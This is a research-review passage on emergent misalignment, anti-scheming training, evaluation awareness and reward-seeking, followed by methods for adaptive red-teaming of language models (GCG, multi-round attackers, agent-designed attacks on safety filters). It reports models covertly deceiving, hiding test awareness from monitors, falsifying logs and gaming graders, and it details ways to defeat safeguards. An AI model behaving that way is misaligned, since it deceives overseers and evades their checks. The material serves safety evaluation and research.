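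In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested those cures with prompts that resembled the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on 90%.

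The cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. A test without the instruction would still have missed some of the misaligned behaviour, but training had removed most of it even when the instruction was present.

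Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. The instruction can then become a cue for the bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained model nearly always called itself Hitler when given the instruction and almost never did without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, which a red-teamer would be unlikely to try, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

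These were small experiments with artificial data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a similar split in a more realistic setting. The researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments where cheating earned full reward. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

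The team then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard safety training method that rewards answers people would approve of, using mostly chatbot-style prompts. Afterwards the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when they acted as agents, a pattern Anthropic called context-dependent misalignment. The result was the same whichever kind of training came first. Adding agentic scenarios to the safety training removed the misalignment, but it also made the training more like the tests, so this result is weaker evidence of a general repair.

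A chat format was enough to bring out the good behaviour, because safety training had taken place in that format. The model need not have known that it was being tested. Multi-turn attacks exploit much the same gap in models trained with single-turn conversations, although those models obeyed an attacker and Anthropic's misbehaved without one.

Other researchers have only partly reproduced the step from cheating to wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. All four models learned to cheat when their prompts described the cheats, and two also learned to when they knew of the cheats only from earlier training documents. Cheating did not consistently lead to misalignment. One of the worst models, with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved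 in 12.8% of cases overall, but much of that came from a single test about framing a colleague, where its rate was 65%. In one variant, the largest model's misalignment score fell. How often cheating leads to broad misalignment remains unsettled, but the finding about safety training concerns models that have already become misaligned.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* on training that targets scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written rules against deception and trained the models to reason about the rules before acting. The training used a narrow set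 of situations, while the tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated, before | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated, after | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, while explicit remarks about being evaluated became more common. To test whether these remarks affected covert actions, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed the remarks and decreased when they added them.

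Training may have made the models more honest and, separately, more likely to think about tests, perhaps because it taught them to look for rules that apply to their situation. Or the models may act honestly partly because they notice the test, in which case they would be less honest wherever they don't notice one.

The published rates put a rough limit on how much of the improvement explicit test awareness can explain. Even if every answer in which the trained o3 mentioned being evaluated would otherwise have been covert, its covert-action rate would be at most 4.9%, far below the original 13%. For o4-mini the limit is 5.8%, compared with an original rate of 8.7%. If the averages cover the same tests, most of o3's improvement and at least a third of o4-mini's must have some other cause.

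That cause might be greater honesty, or it might be awareness that the models didn't put into words. Unspoken awareness occurs in at least some newer models. Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Anti-scheming training had a smaller effect in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an internal test with prompts like those real users send, in which a model might claim to have fixed code that it hadn't. The training cut deception in this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the scheming tests. The gap may exist because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or because the training works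 better on dramatic dilemmas than on everyday exaggeration. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand the difference.

The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal, sabotaging its successor, then gave it anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers hadn't taught this model to resist the training. In a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's chief executive called this the easy case and the one in *Sleeper Agents* the harder one.

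### Awareness that grows without safety training

Like anti-scheming training, general capability training can also make models think about tests more. Explicit evaluation awareness in alignment tests rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its general abilities, which included no safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. In one example, o3 considered whether an apparently private survey would feed into a "hidden evaluation". Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment, and in at least one environment it increased without the reasoning getting longer. OpenAI has seen it grow in newer models too.

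Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed between the end of that run and the released o3, from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers. In a test where the model could deliberately score badly to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Thinking about the evaluators doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model can misjudge what they want or deceive them.

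In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model became honest for the right reasons or just stopped writing its metagaming thoughts down. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal whatever the monitor looks for.

Metagaming appears to be rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The true rates may be higher, because reviewers looked only at cases that an automatic monitor had flagged. Still, if a model reasons about its graders in half of its test answers but almost never in deployment, the test doesn't measure how the model reasons in deployment.

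### Models that side with their grader

A model could learn to try to satisfy whatever process scores it, even when nobody mentions a test. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model and an honest one behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

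They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred a certain coding style and the users preferred the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. If the copies use the style at rates $R_1$ and $R_2$, the measure of siding with the grader is

$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

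A positive value means that the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference. The documents had to state both the grader's and the user's preferences because a model that learns only the grader's may infer that users share it. Putting the preferences in the prompt wouldn't have worked, because some models that saw the two conflict in a prompt took it for a test and sided with the user, which they expected a grader to reward.

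The team applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. The choices were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, the grader favoured one option and either users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law favoured the other. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to choose the grader's option rose during training in all three comparisons. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the gap between them changed little, so the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

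The effect also extended to the model's honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though using that tool was the way to finish the job. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

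The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the formula's scale. The belief that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

If a developer retrains a model like the late version on red-team failures and penalises a broken promise, the model may learn that graders reward honesty in situations like that one, and remain just as ready to lie where it expects graders to reward lying. Højmark and colleagues present this as a risk and haven't shown it happening. Their data come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the released o3 went through safety training that these versions didn't.

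Two checks make the measurement more credible. The team trained three models, each to please a different target: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second. Redwood had already judged that the first model had taken to cheating more strongly.

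### Why training might favour these traits

A trait can spread through training even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Weighting the old answers by $\omega$ gives the new average, so the average changes by

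$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The last step holds because $\omega$ averages to 1. The trait becomes more common if answers that show it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers mention being tested and all of these pass, while 20% of the others fail. A training step halves the probability of every failing answer and raises the probabilities of passing answers in proportion. The share of answers that mention being tested rises from 10% to 11.1%, even though the reward didn't depend on whether they mentioned it. Removing the failures completely would raise the share to 12.2%. If answers that mention being tested had failed as often as the others, the share would have stayed at 10%.

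This kind of selection can't easily explain all of the anti-scheming results. At the rates o3 showed in the tests, removing every covert action would raise explicit awareness of evaluation from 2.3% to only about 2.6%, but it rose to 4.5%. Failures may have been far more common in the training environments, which would allow selection to have a larger effect, or reasoning about written rules may itself have prompted the model to think about evaluation.

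Soubki and colleagues checked the formula on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with a user's hint in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured how much incorrect hints swayed the model, and the formula's estimates closely matched the changes during training. However, the formula describes how a trait spread between two versions of a model, and can't by itself predict which traits will spread next.

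*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a framework that separates the training pressures behind such changes. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards, because a habit that helps with only one kind of task earns reward only on that kind. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was diverse enough.

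If the prediction holds for safety training, it complicates the usual advice to widen the range of red-team prompts. Variety closes the gaps left by training on too few kinds of attack, and Anthropic's agentic scenarios did remove the misbehaviour that remained after chat training. But variety could also reward a model for learning to predict its graders' judgements. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that varied training produces real improvement. Training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Real improvement is the simplest explanation for gains that broad. But every benchmark has a grader, and a model that had learned to please graders in general would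 also do well on benchmarks it had never seen.

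## Which adaptive evaluation practices carry over to language models

Evaluators of image classifiers learned to test the attack as well as the defence, because a weak attack can give a fragile model the same score as a robust one. Most of their practices carry over to language models. The exceptions usually depend on a helpful gradient, a limit on how far the attacker may change the input, or an exact definition of a wrong answer.

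### Five warning signs of a failing attack

In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradient:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. A many-step attack can refine whatever a single step finds, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack.
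- Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time. Someone who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog should always be able to change the answer.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. Trying 100,000 random points near an image is a much cruder search than following a useful gradient.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate. A larger limit includes every change that the smaller one allowed.

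These signs can miss some cases of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradient.

With text, two of the signs of a hidden gradient also appear when nothing is hiding it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and two black-box attacks on nine open models, none of which had a defence designed to hide its gradient. Both black-box attacks did at least as well as GCG on every model, although only GCG used the weights. The comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage, because each attack had just ten steps and GCG normally runs for hundreds. The success of random search is no more reliable as a sign, since random token swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones on an undefended Qwen model.

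An unlimited attack that can change a model's embeddings directly should still succeed 100% of the time, which is why Schwinn and Geisler became suspicious of circuit breakers. An attack limited to ordinary text might not, because there may be no string of words that makes a particular model misbehave.

For language models, the comparison between single-step and multi-step attacks becomes a comparison between attackers without and with feedback. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. If feedback doesn't raise the success rate, the attacker probably isn't using it well.

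An evaluator of a language model can allow more tries, tokens or computing power, much as an evaluator of an image model allows larger changes to an image. If the success rate then stays flat, the attack is either stuck or has found everything there is to find. A rising rate doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues built tests with guaranteed solutions in 2023, and the better attack improved with more tokens but still failed in most cases.

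| Warning sign | Does it work for text? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | Yes, in a changed form | Check that an attacker with feedback beats the same number of independent tries |
| Black-box beats white-box | No | Run the white-box attack on a model with a known failure |
| Unlimited attack falls short of 100% | Only for attacks on embeddings | For ordinary text, use a task that certainly has a solution |
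| Random search finds what gradients miss | No | Treat random search as a baseline that other attacks should beat |
| Larger allowance doesn't help | Partly | Plot success against tries, tokens or computing power |

### Testing the attack on a known failure

A more direct check is to run the attack on a model with a known failure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advised anyone with a new attack to try it on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to build such a model out of the defence under test:

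1. Take an image and make many altered copies, some well inside the allowed limit and others exactly at it.
2. Run the copies through the defended network and record the output of its last layer but one.
3. Train a new final layer that labels the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds an input labelled 1.

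Every outer copy is a solution the attack could find, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The rest of the network stays the same, including any part that hides the gradient, so the attack faces much the same obstacles as before. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to have a success rate of at least 95%.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published image defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time. The evaluators had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

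Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation. The test can be too easy or too hard. A random search with about as many queries serves as a control, and if it often succeeds, passing means little. Random search succeeded more than 75% of the time for one of the two evaluations that passed. The other passed because its mistake was in how the evaluators set the attack's target, not in the attack itself. They had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the altered network makes no errors on the original images.

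For text, Carlini and colleagues' 2023 tests served the same purpose, but they relied on brute force, so they used only the small GPT-2. *Claudini* includes a task that newer models make possible without brute force. The attack must find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen ones. A solution should exist, because the 15 tokens could include the ten and an instruction to repeat them. Of the AI agents that designed attacks for this task, only GPT-5.5 found this approach.

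A developer could also fine-tune a copy of a retrained chatbot to comply with forbidden requests written in one particular style, then see whether red-teamers who don't know the style discover it. This planted failure should be easier to find than one triggered by a secret password, but harder to find than one triggered by any polite request. Success would be weaker evidence that the red-teaming works than it is in the image version of the test, because fine-tuning the whole model might also undo whatever had made the red-teaming less effective.

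The simplest control is the undefended model. If an attack rarely succeeds there, its failure against the defended model tells the developer very little.

### Knowing the defence and tuning the attack

Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices on every query meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the number by comparing an output with the expected one and then subtract it.

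Defences for language models often depend on secrets that are hard to keep. MELON's hidden check, for example, failed more often once the attacker knew how it worked. Red-teamers should also know how the defences they test work. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system, though they didn't do this in their own contest.

An attack tuned to a particular defence can still be simple. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks on thirteen image defences were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They also looked for attack objectives that could reach their best possible score without fooling the classifier. Attacks that try to make a language model produce a set phrase of agreement have the same flaw.

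A red-team-and-retrain pipeline should end with an attack. If it ends with retraining, nobody has tested the model that the developer releases. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, and compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. If the developer changes the defence in response, the next evaluation needs an attack that takes the change into account.

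Outside testers need access as well as information. Carlini and colleagues urge designers to publish their code and trained models, and report that researchers in the 2018 study spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. For language models, Nasr and colleagues add that people should be able to try the defence easily by typing prompts.

### Attackers that learn over many rounds

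An attacker can also tune an attack during the test by learning from each reply. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios with attackers that do this. In one scenario, the model must not reveal a password. In another, it decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker can forge a message that changes a reviewer's score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every combination, over 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker remembered earlier rounds and saw the defender's replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

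The table gives attack success rates. The first two columns of figures cover all 21 scenarios, and the last two come from a repeat of two scenarios, with 60 battles per defender per scenario.

| Defender | First round only | Within 15 rounds | Protecting the password | Forged reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 10% | 2% |
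| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 5% | 43% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures understate what an attacker could do with more rounds. Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses, which the overall averages don't show.

The extra rounds helped because the attacker could learn from them. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without this memory had the same 15 tries and never succeeded.

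In another experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could also remember. Adapting the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation lowered it further, to 14.8%. A tester who keeps one conversation open may therefore overestimate robustness against someone who starts a new one after every refusal. But human red-teamers have used long conversations very successfully against other models, so it's worth testing both long conversations and fresh starts.

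Jain and colleagues also saved the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked again 67.2% of the time on the model that the attacker had originally faced, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two models. Replaying attacks saved from one model can therefore make another look much less vulnerable than it is.

The benchmark can also measure how well a repair works. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%, but the average doesn't show how much the effect varied. The attacker's successes fell from 13 of 45 battles to none in the forged-score scenario and stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

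### Combining attacks and holding some back

Real attackers can try several methods, so an evaluator should count a case as broken if any of them works. Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $n$ cases, the success rate for the union of attacks is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{a,i}$$

The share of requests broken by at least one attack is at least as high as the success rate of the best single attack. If one attack breaks requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks requests 31 to 70, each succeeds on 40%, but together they break 70%. Combining attacks also adds up the judge's false alarms, so the cases that only one attack breaks are worth checking by hand.

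Jain and colleagues report a different kind of union, pooling the distinct successful inputs from their three attackers. They found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best attacker produced alone. This is weaker evidence for combining attackers than it seems, because every successful battle produced a different input, so the pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 are just the total numbers of successes. The best attackers alone had 15, 16 and 24, and running each of them three times would probably have produced more distinct inputs than pooling did. To learn whether the attackers complement each other, an evaluator would need to count the scenarios each one breaks.

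Testing with near-copies of the same attack adds little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a version that differs only in its random start. They also warn against testing only with attacks that the developer used in training, even if those were the strongest available, because the defence has been tuned against them. For language models, the safest approach is to keep a whole family of attacks out of training, such as gradient-based suffixes, long conversations or rewrites by another model. Keeping back only some prompts from each family doesn't show whether the model can resist a new kind of attack.

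Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning for safety on adversarial prompts in natural language. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that also uses natural language, fell from 98% to 75%, but that of GCG rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only with natural-language attacks would have reported an improvement and missed that the model had become more vulnerable to GCG.

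### Why text has no equivalent of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a ready-made union of attacks for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that evaluators have nothing to tune. Its four attacks are two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries.

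The improved PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps. At intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point found so far.

One version also replaces the usual loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. Suppose the network gives each possible label a score, with $z_y$ for the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores. The new loss is

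$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the network far more confident, but the loss stays at −0.5. Scaling up the scores therefore isn't enough to hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that used slightly more compute, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The standard version lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test and say evaluators should also use attacks tuned to the defence.

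Such a suite needs a limit on the attacker's changes, a correct label, and a fixed copy of the model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why all three are usually missing for language models.

Researchers rarely set any limit on a text attack, since any input might cause a failure. This makes defences hard to compare and makes it unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful output, but this shows little about the model. Some studies let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

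A harmful answer has no exact definition, so researchers rely on judges that make mistakes, and an attack may fool the judge along with the model. Tests of agents partly avoid this problem. Jain and colleagues check for a fixed result, such as whether a protected password appears in the output, but their check sometimes missed passwords that appeared inside refusals.

Companies update commercial chatbots without announcing it and filter their inputs and outputs. If an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, blocked the prompt or changed something unrelated. They can at least record the date and model version and save the transcripts.

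For now, developers have general methods instead of a standard suite of attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider reinforcement learning and automated search promising, but less reliable than PGD is for images. They also warn developers not to treat these attacks as a target. If every developer trained against a fixed suite, it would soon have the same weakness as any other fixed collection.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the more optimistic view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to prevent than adversarial images. A chatbot has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context. They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study small problems with exact rules. Limits on pixel changes gave image researchers a common problem of this kind.

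### Plotting success against computing power

A success rate after a fixed number of tries ignores how much computation each try takes. One step of GCG may run the model more than a hundred times, while trying a ready-made prompt runs it once. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot success against the computation each attack uses, measured in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ weights over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 trillion to process 1,000 tokens. Computing gradients adds roughly twice that many.

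A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests an attack has broken after each number of steps against the average number of operations spent per request by then. A useful summary is the average number of operations at which the attack has broken half of the requests.

The table compares GCG with an attack that picks at random from eight ready-made disguises, on three sizes of the same model. Compute is in trillions of operations, and the success rates are for ten steps.

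| Qwen2.5 model | GCG, cost to break half | Disguises, cost to break half | GCG success | Disguises success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

GCG needed about 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of that increase only reflects the compute needed to run a model roughly 15 times larger, although the lower success rate suggests some real resistance as well. The disguises needed less than three times as much compute against the largest model and worked nearly as well. An attacker would choose the disguises, so the relevant figure is the compute needed by whichever successful attack uses the least.

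Attackers can also use less compute by searching on a smaller model. GCG prompts found on a 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests when used against Qwen3-8B. The success rate then levelled off, so more searching on the small model wouldn't have helped much.

The curves also showed that Tülu 3, an open model trained in several stages, became more vulnerable to the disguises during training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the disguises needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests. After the last stage, they needed 25.7 trillion, and their success rate had risen from 50% to 90%. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after any later training, even if it isn't meant to affect safety.

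Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't tune the attacks to a particular model's defences, and they stopped after ten steps. Their figures are best read as the effort some familiar attacks require, and a better attack could require much less.

### AI agents as evaluators

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents can break image defences, partly supported Tramèr and colleagues' view that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of real defences. Another agent, based on a stronger model, broke 21% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from working with real research code.

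*Claudini* (2026) reports better results on a different task, in which agents write new attack algorithms for language models. An agent starts with more than 30 published attacks and their scores. It proposes a new method, writes the code, runs it with a fixed amount of computing power, and uses the result to plan the next attempt. The researchers then measure the finished methods on cases the agent hasn't seen.

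Against one of OpenAI's safety filters, the best published attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80%. Against the larger Meta-SecAlign model, an agent-designed attack always succeeded, while the best published attack reached 82% after automatic tuning.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. But such combining and tuning may be what evaluators need most, since poor tuning had spoiled many tests of image defences. An agent that tries a hundred variations could catch many such mistakes, and *Claudini* argues that this automated search should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. People still had to choose the goal, and they could step in if an agent began to exploit the scoring.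 The attacks also need the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems don't have.

Developers can test their own models this way without publishing the weights. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to look for prompt injections in its production models. GPT-Red can write and run code, and try an attack on the target before submitting a final version. To keep the test realistic, it is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, such as a downloaded report. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. But GPT-Red sometimes has access to the probabilities the target assigned to its own output, which most outsiders can't see.

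Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the people. In the earlier contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people collectively beat an automated search, so the human advantage may be shrinking. It probably hasn't disappeared because, as Jain and colleagues point out, AI attackers can refuse to use some strategies, which skilled people can still pursue.

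OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and evaluation, an overlap that Carlini and colleagues warned about. If GPT-Red rarely succeeds against GPT-5.6, that could mean the model has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI also tests in settings that differ from the training environments, which gives better evidence. Testing with attackers that weren't used in training would also give better evidence.

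### Does making attacks more expensive count as protection?

Researchers disagree about how much computing power an evaluator should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit and hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't think this describes a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within a day. Athalye and colleagues add that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

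Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and won't spend more on an attack than they expect to gain. On this view, a developer succeeds by making attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, even if some attacks still work. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers go further and think several imperfect layers of protection may together be enough.

Cost protects people when an attacker would have to spend more on a success than they would gain from it. If each try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker spends $c/p$ on average for each success. Suppose a try costs $0.10 and retraining cuts the success probability from 1% to 0.01%. The average cost of a success rises from $10 to $1,000, enough to deter someone who would gain $50.

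The protection is much weaker if the attacker can reuse a successful prompt. Suppose the prompt works two times out of three, about the rate at which Jain and colleagues' saved attacks worked again on the same model. Sending it to 1,000 people would cost another $100 and succeed about 667 times, bringing the average cost to less than $2. The developer can raise the cost again by finding and blocking the prompt quickly. But if a single success reveals dangerous instructions that anyone can copy, blocking the prompt afterwards won't undo the harm.

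An estimate of the computing power an attacker needs can mislead in the same way as a low attack success rate. The most efficient known attack gives only an upper limit, because a more efficient one may exist. The agents in *Claudini* raised the success rate against OpenAI's safety filter from 47.5% to 80% without using more computing power per attack. A developer who had relied on the older attacks would have overestimated the computing power needed to break the filter.

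Part of the disagreement is about what the developer claims. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a model can't be broken, but it refutes the claim that an attacker with $1,000 will fail only if the attack fits within that budget. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to state a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, so that others can test their exact claim.

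The same team's two defences against prompt injection perform differently by this standard. Meta-SecAlign forced the search attack to make only a few extra queries, which would hardly matter to most attackers. SecPO usually withstood hundreds of tries, enough to make a considerable difference to an attacker who pays for each one.
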